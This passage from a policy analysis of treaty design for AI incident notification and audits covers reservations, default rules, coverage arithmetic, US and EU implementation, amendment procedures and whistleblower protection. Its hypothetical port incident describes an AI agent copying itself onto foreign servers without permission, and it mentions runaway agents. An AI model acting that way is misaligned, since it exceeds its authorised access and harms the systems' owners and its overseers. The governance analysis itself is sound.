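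Other protocols have left larger gaps in membership. By 2006, 170 countries had ratified the UN's framework convention on climate change, but only 109 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which held the binding emission targets. The United States had ratified the convention but not the protocol. A country can also easily leave a separate protocol while staying in the main treaty. In 2005, after losing a case brought by Mexico, the United States withdrew from the protocol that let the ICJ hear disputes about consular rights, but it remained a party to the main convention on consular relations.

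For AI, this suggests putting notification and basic audits in the main treaty. Duties that few states are ready for, such as unannounced inspections of data centres, could go into a protocol. If notification itself went into a protocol, governments could join the main treaty without having to notify anyone of AI incidents.

### Who has to act

Galbraith (2013) found in *Treaty Options* that it makes a great deal of difference whether a treaty requires a state to accept a duty or to refuse it, although in theory it should make little, since a declaration takes one letter either way. She compared clauses that let the ICJ hear disputes about a treaty. Van Aaken (2014) reports in *Behavioral International Law and Economics* that 95% of states remained under the Court's jurisdiction where they could escape it only through an implied right to make reservations. Where the treaty expressly offered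 a way out, 80% remained. Where states had to declare that they accepted jurisdiction, an average of 5% did so.

These figures fit psychologists' finding that people tend to keep the default. Ministries have further reasons to keep it, since a declaration may require a legal review, agreement between departments and a minister's signature.

However, the wording does not explain the whole gap between 80% and 5%, because the two kinds of clause tend to appear in treaties on different subjects. Clauses that require acceptance appear mostly in environmental treaties, where governments prefer committees and regular reports to lawsuits. Only four of the 34 parties to a 1998 protocol on heavy metals accepted either the Court or compulsory arbitration. Clauses that allow refusal are common in treaties against terrorism, corruption and drugs, where governments are more often on the same side. Some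 negotiators presumably chose to require acceptance because they already knew that few states wanted the Court.

Galbraith's comparison of human rights treaties is a fairer test because it stays within one field. Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* summarises her finding that states usually join optional protocols at much higher rates than they accept optional clauses inside the main treaty, although the legal effect is the same. Galbraith explains that a separate document attracts more attention. She advises negotiators who want a robust treaty to use opt-out clauses or rely on ordinary reservations, and to fall back on an optional protocol if neither is possible.

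A treaty that offers a menu of options can also set a default. Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may choose among four courts and tribunals for their disputes, and arbitration applies to those that don't choose. As of 2016, 44 of 164 parties had chosen, and the default bound the other 120 to arbitration.

Van Aaken applies the same reasoning to objections. A treaty could reverse the Vienna rule and count silence as an objection to a reservation, or it could let a small minority, perhaps 10% of the parties, defeat a reservation by objecting. Under the 10% rule, two states in a treaty of twenty could block a reservation. That would protect the text well, but it would also let two rivals of the reserving state block a harmless one.

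Defaults will probably have the most effect on governments with little at stake. The United States and China will have lawyers read every line of an AI treaty, so a convenient default is unlikely to win their consent to foreign auditors. It may win the consent of forty states with no frontier developer, which would be useful for contact points and shared forms but add little to audit coverage.

### How often states reserve

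Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, counted the reservations attached to a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the UN. Overall, 91% of the agreements had none. The share was 99% for agreements on economics, 98% for the environment, 87% for security and 68% for human rights.

The 91% figure makes reservations look rarer than they would be in a large AI treaty. The sample includes many agreements between two states, which leave no real room for reservations. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) counts reservations at the time an agreement took effect, so it leaves out reservations by states that joined later. Among the 47 security agreements, 13% had reservations, which is about six cases.

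The paper's explanation of the pattern is more useful to a drafter than the percentages. Koremenos and Hong distinguish two problems negotiators can face. In a distribution problem, states want to cooperate but prefer different versions of the rule. In a coordination problem, cooperation achieves little or does harm unless states settle on exactly one version. If two countries ban child labour and one sets the limit at 15 and the other at 18, both prefer this to no treaty. If two rivals promise to "reduce ballistic weapons" and one cuts far more than the other, the one that cut more would rather have had no treaty.

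Vague wording and reservations are a sensible answer to distribution problems that occur without coordination problems, as in many of the human rights agreements in the sample. Once the paper accounts for these problems and the number of parties, whether an agreement concerns human rights no longer explains the difference by itself. The paper was a work in progress, and researchers had to judge which problems each agreement faced, but the distinction between distribution problems with and without coordination problems does not depend on the statistics.

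An AI treaty involves both kinds of difficulty. The trigger, the reporting form and the contact point are coordination problems, as when States A, B and C used three meanings of "serious". The amount of auditing is closer to the child labour case. If one party audits every model above the threshold and another audits only the largest, the first is still better off than if the second audited none. This changes under mutual recognition, because a party must then accept certificates based on lighter audits, as State Q would have to accept State P's. A drafter can therefore let parties audit different amounts only if the treaty exempts the lighter audits from recognition.

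### Whether demanding texts lose members

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the duties were light. If each party to a notification treaty could define an incident to suit itself, every party could comply without the treaty changing what it reports. Negotiators often defend loose texts like this on the ground that strict ones would drive states away.

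The same three political scientists also modelled how membership affects depth in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ranked by how much pollution they want, from least to most. Members choose one policy for all of them by majority vote. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preference wins, but if only the first five join, the third state's wins and the policy is stricter. Downs and colleagues concluded that a treaty can start with the committed states and admit others as they become willing, which greatly reduces the conflict between breadth and depth. They tested this against the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements.

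Gilligan replied that the conflict follows from the assumption that all members adopt the same policy. In his model, states bargain over a separate level for each member, as they did for emissions under the Montreal Protocol. Adding a reluctant state then gives the others no reason to do less, and leaving it out only loses its contribution. He also pointed out the odd result that, under a single policy, the first and second states in the five-member treaty could pollute more than before and still comply, since the common standard is looser than their own.

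Both models apply to AI, but to different clauses. The reporting trigger must be the same for every party, so each reluctant state that joins the negotiations may make its definition vaguer. Parties can differ in their evaluation budgets, the number of models they audit and the help they give others, so for these clauses Gilligan's argument supports inviting every state. His odd result is a reason to write the audit standard as a minimum, so that no party can treat it as permission to relax a stricter law.

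*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested the question on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. It estimated how certain treaty features each affected the number of ratifications up to 2006, holding the other features constant and allowing for how many years each treaty had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
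|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Help for developing countries | Over seven times as many |

Although audits are a form of monitoring, the result for monitoring gives little evidence of how states would react to an audit clause. Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had a monitoring clause, and they accept that most of these clauses may be too weak to deter anyone. Environmental monitoring often means that a government reports on itself, and sending evaluators into a company to test its most valuable product is far more intrusive. The very large effect of help for developing countries is probably partly because negotiators who offer help are usually already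 aiming for worldwide membership.

The 30% loss for specific targets is the most relevant figure for AI negotiators, because a trigger and a deadline in hours are specific duties. However, the study counts every ratification equally, so it cannot show which states did not ratify. For warnings, which states are missing matters more than how many.

There is also a theoretical case for looseness, but it may not carry over to incident reporting. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models treaties on a shared good such as a stable climate, and finds that broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave every country better off than narrow, deep, long-lasting ones. That result depends on small contributions adding up, as small cuts in carbon emissions do. If a hundred countries only partly keep their promises to send warnings, the one warning that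 was necessary may not be sent.

### Three texts and their coverage

Three hypothetical drafts of an AI treaty illustrate these arguments, though the figures are not forecasts. The strict draft has full notification and audit duties, and states hosting 35% of frontier developers join it. The loose draft lets each party accept half of the duties, and states hosting 90% join. The two-part draft requires every party to accept all the notification duties but only 40% of the audit duties, and states hosting 70% join. Coverage is the share of developers whose host state has joined, multiplied by the share of the duties that state accepts. The strict draft covers 35%, the loose one 45%, and the two-part one 70% for notification and 28% for audits (0.70 × 0.40).

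| Text | Notification | Audits | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Loose, every party takes half of each | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Loose, every party takes notification only | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Loose, every party takes audits only | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| Two-part | 70% | 28% | 49% |

The three loose rows have the same average but describe very different treaties, including one under which nobody has to warn anyone. A drafter who reports only that the loose text covers 45% leaves out this difference, which is the most important fact about the text.

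The two-part text has the highest average when notification and audits count equally. It beats the strict text if notification makes up more than about 17% of the total value, and it beats a loose text whose parties take half of each if notification makes up more than about 40%. If the loose text's parties all took only notification, the two-part text would beat it only if notification made up less than about 58%. Someone who cares only about audits should prefer the strict text, at 35% compared with 28% for the two-part text.

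Measuring coverage also assumes that each duty is useful without the others. For a warning to arrive, the company has to tell its government, the government has to send a notice, and the recipient needs an office that reads it. A party that accepts only two of these three duties scores 67%, even though the warnings never arrive. This kind of average makes sense for audits, because testing a model is informative even without reading the company's records, but it is badly misleading for notification.

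Letting parties choose which duties to accept causes a further problem for mutual recognition. Suppose there are four audit duties and each party picks two. There are six possible pairs, so if parties choose at random, any two parties have a one in six chance of picking the same pair. They also have a one in six chance of having no duty in common, even though each counts as accepting half of the duties.

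The share of developers is also a poor measure of the share of danger, since the 35% could include all of the companies with the most capable models or none of them.

The membership figures are guesses, and small changes in them can alter the ranking. If the states joining the two-part text hosted 60% of developers instead of 70%, its average would fall to 42%, below that of the loose text. Negotiators will hear confident predictions about who would refuse to sign, often from governments that want the text weakened. It would be sensible to calculate coverage for a range of memberships and to ask reluctant governments which clause they object to.

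### Sorting the requests

A drafter can ask of each provision whether one party's departure would spoil it for the others. If it would, no departure is acceptable. This rules out departures from the trigger, both 24-hour deadlines, the contents of the first notice, the contact point, the meaning of a confidentiality mark, the audit threshold, and the minimum access an audit needs before other parties must accept it. A state that still has to pass a reporting law can use the common form voluntarily until it is ready to join.

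Whether or not a request passes this test, the drafter should next ask whether changing the text for all parties would meet the objection. If several governments object to reporting events on sealed military networks, the reporting trigger could exclude, for all parties, any system that has never left such a network. A lack of reports would then mean the same thing for every government.

The remaining obstacles affect only some states and concern provisions that would still work if states applied them differently. For these, the treaty can list departures. Each should be no wider than the obstacle it addresses and needs terms like those in the mercury convention.

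| Listed departure | Notice and reasons | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for audits of models used only inside a company | On joining, naming the missing staff or law and a date for supplying it | Two years | The conference may extend once, for one year, after a progress report |
| Only host-country staff may handle a model's weights | On joining, citing the export-control law that requires it | Three years | The conference may extend if auditors report that foreign experts could still choose and watch the tests |
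| Substitute proof for a classified model | In each audit's published summary, with the type of secret | When that audit's findings lapse | The auditor judges each time whether the proof was adequate |

The secretariat should publish all departures in one register, and audit reports should note when the first or second departure applied, so that another party can decide whether to ask for a further test. A party could narrow or withdraw a departure at any time but could not widen it or claim a new one after joining. This would close the gap in the Council of Europe convention, whose parties can loosen their declarations about companies whenever they choose.

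The defaults should favour the common text. A state that joins without declaring a departure should be bound by every core duty, and a departure should lapse unless the state renews it. If Galbraith is right about inertia, these defaults will help keep states bound by the common text. But a government with a real difficulty may miss a renewal deadline through carelessness, so the secretariat should send a reminder six months before each departure expires.

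The treaty should also not let a state decide for itself whether a departure applies. When the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded matters within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by" itself. France adopted a similar exclusion, but when it sued Norway, Norway invoked that exclusion against France and won in 1957. Reciprocity made the exclusion worthless to states that wanted to bring cases, and only five declarations still contain such an exclusion. In a notification treaty, reciprocity would not discourage these exclusions in the same way.

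Suppose State S is home to 20 percent of frontier developers, out of the 70 percent that the two-part text would cover. It wants to postpone audits of internal models because its auditors need clearances that will take eighteen months to issue. It also wants to leave out of its notices any incident that it considers a matter of national security. The first request fits the list of permitted departures, because S names the shortage and gives an end date within the two years allowed.

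The second would make the trigger unreliable, since S could apply it to a civilian company's runaway agent as easily as to a missile laboratory. The other parties can offer the exclusion for sealed military networks and point out that the first notice requires no information about how a system works or what it was for. If S still refuses, they have to choose between 50% coverage with a clear meaning and a nominal 70% in which 20 points depend on S's opinion of each incident. They could reasonably take the 70% if they expected S to report most civilian accidents. But S's rivals would immediately demand the same exemption, and if they got it, no party would have a firm duty to warn.

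## Putting the uniform core into national law and keeping it current

State S asked for its exemption openly, but a government that accepts every clause can still end up with different rules at home. Before a clause reaches a company, it passes through ratification, a statute, a regulator's guidance and a reporting form, and officials can change its meaning at each step.

Countries differ in how a treaty enters their law. In France and the Netherlands, a ratified and published treaty is part of domestic law, and courts can apply its clauses if they are precise enough. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect on companies until Parliament legislates. The difference matters little for incident reporting, because the model clause obliges each government to require reports from its companies. A judge could hardly fine a company under a clause addressed to governments, so nearly every party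 would need a statute with penalties.

Many countries would have little existing law to build on. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the bodies responsible for the rules have mandates older than the technology, so they will tend to fit a new duty into their existing procedures.

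### One clause on its way to a company

In the port incident described earlier, a shipping company in State X found at 06:00 on a Monday that its AI agent had copied itself onto a port authority's servers in State Y. Suppose the treaty reads: "Each party shall require developers and operators to inform it within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has entered computer systems in another state without permission." The table shows how that sentence changes as it passes through X's institutions, each time for a respectable reason.

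| Step | What X's officials write | Their reason | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official translation, approved at ratification | "Unlawfully" in place of "without permission" | Courts already know the term | Entry through an unprotected system may not count |
| Statute | A *provider* must report within *one working day* of *becoming aware* | The data protection law uses the same words | Operators drop out, suspicion is not enough, and the clock stops at weekends |
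| Regulator's guidance | A provider is aware once its investigation has confirmed the entry | Fewer false alarms | The company decides when the clock starts |
| Online form | A compulsory field for the type of harm: injury, outage or loss of data | The regulator reuses its cybersecurity form | Nobody can submit a report of a harmless event |

The shipping company is an operator, so it has no duty to report to X's regulator. It tells the agent's developer, which investigates and confirms the intrusion at 17:00 on Friday. The developer's deadline of one working day therefore falls at 17:00 on the following Monday, six days and eleven hours after the treaty's deadline. The developer then finds that the form has no box for an intrusion that harmed nobody, and abandons the report. If the port had left a factory password on its servers, the developer's lawyers might add that the intrusion was not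 unlawful. German criminal law, for instance, punishes spying on data only if the offender overcame some protection.

State X has broken the treaty and cannot use its own law as an excuse. But the developer has obeyed every rule that X gave it, so X cannot fairly punish the developer, and the stray agent is still on the servers of State Y's port.

### What Washington could promise

The United States has these steps, and its fifty state legislatures can also pass their own AI laws. It had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). California's reporting duty is in force, and New York's begins on 1 January. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to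 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it considered the bill "unfixable", and that the bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent.

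None of this has cancelled the California or New York law. A president cannot void a state law by executive order, and a federal agency can displace one only with authority from Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its act with a lighter one in May, before any court had ruled on the original.

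Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year preemption of state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a shorter one, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the subjects an AI treaty would cover.

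On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the bar with a federal minimum, so that state laws "more protective" than the federal one would survive. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The effect will depend largely on how courts compare the two laws. Suppose the federal act required reports within 24 hours, but only of incidents that kill or injure. California allows 15 days in most cases, but also covers some harmless deception by a model. California's law would then be more protective on what a company must report but less protective on when. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the more protective provisions of each, or compare them as wholes and discard one.

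At a debate that Keith covered on 1 December, the CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wanted a single standard for all fifty states and worried that states would define AI products differently. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, objected to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Both have a point, and a treaty does not require choosing between them. A federal floor is compatible with a uniform core as long as the federal duty covers every event that triggers reporting under the treaty, since stricter state laws would only add reports. A ban on state reporting duties would be harmful if the federal duty replacing them were narrower than the treaty's.

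The November 2026 election makes a stronger bill more likely, though President Trump can veto it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, but thought states might still move faster than Congress. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, the 56 Democrats would need eleven Republicans.

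| Promise to other governments | Could Washington keep it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Run a contact point at all hours | Yes, by executive decision |
| Pass on incidents that federal agencies know of | Yes, within the limits of secrecy law |
| Pass on reports that companies file in California or New York | Only if the state office shares them |
| Make developers report within 24 hours | No, because Congress has not imposed the duty |
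| Make developers admit independent auditors | No, for the same reason |

The third row is weaker than it looks. California's law allows its Office of Emergency Services to send reports to the federal government but does not require it to. Under the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Printz v. United States*, the federal government cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. An agreement with the states could help, but a foreign government would then depend on a California state office for its warnings.

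The obstacle is more political than constitutional. Congress can regulate trade between the states, and it can also pass laws to carry out a valid treaty, as the Supreme Court held in 1920. A federal clause like the one in the Council of Europe convention would therefore excuse the United States from duties it has the power to carry out. Drafters would do better to leave the clause out and ask the United States to enact a federal reporting duty before it ratifies. Until then, an executive agreement covering the first two rows would commit the government only to what it can deliver.

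### One regulation and 27 sets of officials

The European Union avoids one of the steps at which State X went wrong, because a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states and no national parliament rewrites the duty. The Commission publishes guidelines and a reporting template for everyone. The EU's Court of Justice can make a final ruling on what a disputed word means, while a treaty usually has no such court.

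National differences return when officials apply the Act, which has 24 equally authentic language versions. For most high-risk systems, reports go to a national authority with its own budget and its own view of what is serious. Member states also write their own rules on many of the penalties, and several were late in naming their authorities. A company that has the same incident in Lisbon and Warsaw therefore reports under the same article to two regulators, who may ask different questions. The result is still far more uniform than in the United States, which suggests how much a single binding text can do even when many authorities administer it.

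The EU also has directives, which set a goal and leave each member state to legislate. NIS2, the network security directive, works this way. An AI treaty that uses the wording "each party shall take measures to ensure" would be closer to a directive, and drafters who want the effect of a regulation have to word the treaty like one.

### Keeping the statutes alike

If the treaty's article on company reports were written as a ready-made rule, beginning "A developer or operator shall inform the competent authority within 24 hours", a legislature could attach it to a short act and give it the force of law. Britain did this with the rules on diplomatic immunity in 1964 and on carriage of goods by sea in 1971, putting the treaty's own articles in a schedule to each statute. Legislators will copy wording that suits them, as New York did with California's definition of an incident. Copying keeps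 statutes and their definitions from diverging, but it doesn't do the same for guidance, and judges in different countries can still interpret a word like "permission" differently.

Market pressure is unlikely to make incident reporting uniform without national laws. Some researchers expect companies to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere because running two systems is expensive. Schwab and colleagues cite the counter-argument that a developer can sell one model worldwide and cheaply change only the paperwork. Incident reports are paperwork, so a developer could send a full report to EU regulators and a less detailed one elsewhere.

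A shared form helps prevent this if the treaty fixes its compulsory fields and lets parties add fields but not remove any. State X's form would then have included a box for "no known harm". National regulators could put their own questions on a second page that the company completes later, so that questions about consumer complaints, for example, would not delay a warning.

One entry point for all reports would also help. The European Commission had proposed a single EU-level point for cyber and data incidents. On 21 October 2026, member states' governments in the Council instead backed a national entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council also wants to extend the deadline for reporting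 a personal data breach from 72 hours to 96, and to require reports only where the breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. None of this is law, and talks with the European Parliament cannot start until its members agree their position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents through a central portal, the Single Reporting Platform. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) gives the timetable: a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72, and a final report within a month or once a fix is available. NIS2 duties apply in parallel, so a firm covered by both laws may have to file a second report on the same break-in.

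Given that overlap, a portal saves a company from sending several messages, but the company still has to work out which laws the event has triggered. A better portal would collect facts (which system and countries are involved, and whether anyone can still stop the event) and leave officials to decide which laws apply.

Treaty drafters face a version of the choice in Brussels, between national portals and a single portal at the secretariat. If companies reported straight to the secretariat, national governments could not withhold a warning, and it would arrive up to 24 hours sooner. But few governments would accept hearing about their own companies from an international office, and a single database of unrepaired weaknesses would attract hostile intelligence services. National portals with an identical form are easier to agree on. They are slower, but requiring them to forward the first notice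 automatically could recover some of the lost time.

Other parties could also check a draft law before it takes effect. EU members already do this with technical product rules. A government sends the draft to the Commission and normally waits three months, during which the Commission and other members can comment. The Court of Justice made the procedure enforceable in 1996, when it held that national courts must not apply a technical rule that the government had failed to submit.

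An AI treaty could ask each state to deposit its draft statute, guidance and form six months before ratifying. Reviewers would probably have noticed State X's "one working day" in an afternoon. The deposit has to come before ratification, because a state that has already joined can still weaken the treaty through its national law. Congress gave the President the power to refuse chemical weapons inspections eighteen months after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some legislatures will resent foreign comments on their bills, and review will delay some ratifications, though the delay matters little to a state whose law is ready.

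### Numbers that go out of date

Even a rule that every country copies exactly will need updating, and computing thresholds become outdated quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. A model trained with that amount would fall below both a treaty threshold of 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

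Treaties often put numbers, forms and lists in a technical annex, which the parties can change more easily than the main text. Under tacit acceptance, a change to the annex binds every party that does not object by a deadline, so a party's failure to respond does not delay the change.

Shipping adopted this method after its older procedure failed. An amendment to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. None of the six sets of amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force. Under the 1974 version, amendments to most technical rules take effect unless enough parties object. Parties have two years to object by default, and always at least one. An amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's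 tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect for everyone except the objectors six months after the objection period ends.

An AI version of the tonnage rule would let states hosting half of the frontier developers block a new threshold by objecting. This would stop a majority made up of states without developers from imposing tests that nobody can run. It might also give the United States a veto on its own, depending on who counts as a frontier developer.

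Aviation standards change faster and allow more variation between states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) keeps its technical standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council, an elected group of member states, adopts amendments by a two-thirds vote. An amendment takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of ICAO's members disapproves. Article 38 lets any state depart from a standard it finds impracticable if it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference. After an amendment, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice, and the Council informs all the other states.

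A country that files a difference from an international standard can face restrictions abroad. If an aircraft did not meet an international airworthiness standard when its government certified it, the certificate must list the failings, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. Audits of AI models could work the same way. The certificate would list each requirement the audit did not meet, and other parties to the agreement could refuse to accept it.

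The system of filing differences depends on states being candid, and ICAO's own auditors have found that many states do not report all their differences. The system would also be too permissive for incident warnings, since any state could exempt itself from the trigger by filing a difference. A drafter could instead require each state to disclose any gap between its law and the core, and treat the state as in breach until it closed the gap. States would presumably report gaps even less often under that rule, so the secretariat would need to compare the laws itself.

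### Three versions of the Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations let each state refuse an amendment for itself. WHO members adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The Director-General notified governments on 19 September, which gave them ten months to reject the changes or make reservations. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had done neither. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasted this with WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which binds a state only after it ratifies.

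Eleven states refused: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. WHO officials counted the results in spring 2026, and *Update from the World Health Organization* (Shideed and Barragán Montes) listed three texts in force at once.

| Version in force | Parties | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| With the amendments of 2014, 2022 and 2024 | 184 | All the others |
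| With those of 2014 and 2022 | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| With those of 2014 only | 4 | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

Germany was no longer on the list of refusals by then. The four states in the last row had rejected the 2022 amendments, whose only purpose was to shorten the timetable for later amendments from 24 months to 12. They stayed on the 24-month timetable, so the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them on 19 September 2026. The Netherlands has refused the 2024 amendments as well. Any of the other three that did not object in time now has the 2024 changes without the 2022 ones, which is a fourth version of the text.

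Seven of the eleven governments that refused said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The shorter timetable was meant to speed up change, but a longer one might have avoided these refusals. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have refused on political grounds, and it is unclear when they might reconsider.

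The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health department (HHS) argued in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, and that they would bind the country despite its decision to leave the organisation. The first argument was wrong, and experts quoted in the fact-check *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called it "entirely untrue". The second was sound enough to explain why the country acted before the deadline, because silence would have counted as consent. After the announced US departure in January 2026, WHO still counted the United States as a party, under the older text.

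When silence counts as acceptance, an amendment can also bind a country before its parliament has finished reviewing it. In Australia, the first referral of the World Health Assembly's amendments to parliament's treaties committee lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. The committee received them again on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for refusing them. It took 307 submissions and held its public hearing on 23 October, a month after the amendments took effect.

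So far the split has probably done limited damage to disease warnings, because every version keeps the duty to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. The difficulties are in the new parts. WHO's Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", an alert level that does not exist for states on the older texts. It is also unclear whether those states may sit on the new committee that oversees implementation. If the amendments had changed the trigger itself, a government's silence would have meant different things depending on which version it followed, as it did for States A, B and C.

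### Speed against a single text

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires unanimity, which rules out such a split but lets one party stop any change. WHO's own constitution has a rule between the two. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and acceptance by two thirds of the members, and then binds every member, including those that voted against it. The United Nations Treaty Collection records that one such amendment, adopted on 16 May 1998, came into force on 15 September 2005. It only adjusted the membership of WHO's executive board, and governments might have accepted a more urgent change faster.

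The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a quicker route to a single text. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both the developing and the richer countries, can tighten the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every party six months after official notice, with no right to refuse. Adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

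The table starts from a threshold that was right when the parties agreed on it and applies the earlier assumption that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year.

| Amendment rule | Example | Time to take effect | Threshold too high by then | Texts in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every party must accept | Council of Europe AI convention | No limit | No limit | One |
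| Two thirds accept, all are bound | WHO constitution, 1998 amendment | 7 years 4 months | About 3,000 times | One |
| Silence binds, any state may refuse | Health Regulations, 2024 amendments | 15 months | About 4 times | Three or more |
| Silence binds, a third of parties can block | Safety of Life at Sea | At least 18 months | About 5 times | One, except for objectors |
| Vote binds, nobody may refuse | Montreal Protocol adjustments | 6 months after notice | About 1.7 times | One |

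The Montreal rule best suits the audit threshold, because mutual recognition fails if parties use different thresholds. Governments will hesitate to agree in advance to be bound by a vote. Parliaments could approve a range for the threshold once, at ratification, perhaps from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and a vote to move it outside that range would need their fresh consent. This would answer the objection of the seven governments that refused the health amendments for lack of parliamentary approval, but not the objection of a government that distrusts the organisation. Adding a new kind of reportable incident should take the slower route, because it changes what companies must do, not only how many models the rule covers.

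The range works only if national law follows the annex. A British statute allows shipping regulations to refer to an international instrument as amended from time to time, so amendments take effect in Britain without new legislation. In the United States, by contrast, a federal appeals court in Washington declined in 2006 to enforce decisions that the Montreal Protocol's parties had taken after the country ratified, reasoning that Congress had not made them law. An American reporting act would therefore need to direct an agency to adopt each new threshold by regulation within the six months before the change takes effect. The FRONTIER Act as introduced and Utah's failed bill both used a fixed figure of 10^26 operations. If Congress passes a similar law, each revision of the annex will need another act of Congress.

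## Enforcing the uniform core

A government can copy the treaty's wording into its statute, keep every threshold current, and still fail to report that one of its companies has lost control of an AI agent. Penalties won't help until someone discovers that the incident went unreported.

### How a missing notice comes to light

Skipped audits are easier to detect than unreported incidents. Audits fall due on fixed occasions, so a model on public sale without a published audit summary is evidence that an audit was skipped. There is no such evidence when a company trains a model for internal use and never declares it. Unmentioned incidents are also hard to detect, because outsiders don't know that a notice was due.

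A victim abroad may notice an AI agent's intrusion, but Australian officials learned of the breach of the Medicare portal only when OpenAI wrote to them. A victim that does notice may not know whose agent it is. An agent built on a commercial model usually has to keep sending requests to the computers that run the model, so the company operating them can search its records for requests that match the intrusion. A treaty could oblige companies to run such a search when a victim's government asks. The search would not find an agent running on a downloaded model.

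Employees are usually the first to know of a violation, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes unusually detailed treaty language for protecting them. The text covers staff, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families. It cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them, provides channels for anonymous reports, and obliges parties to offer whistleblowers asylum. According to the commentary, nuclear safeguards encourage internal reporting but don't protect informants from their own governments. A reporting treaty could adopt the channels and the ban on gagging contracts almost unchanged. Asylum would be harder to negotiate, since a government might accept a duty to warn but refuse to sign a text that encourages its engineers to defect.

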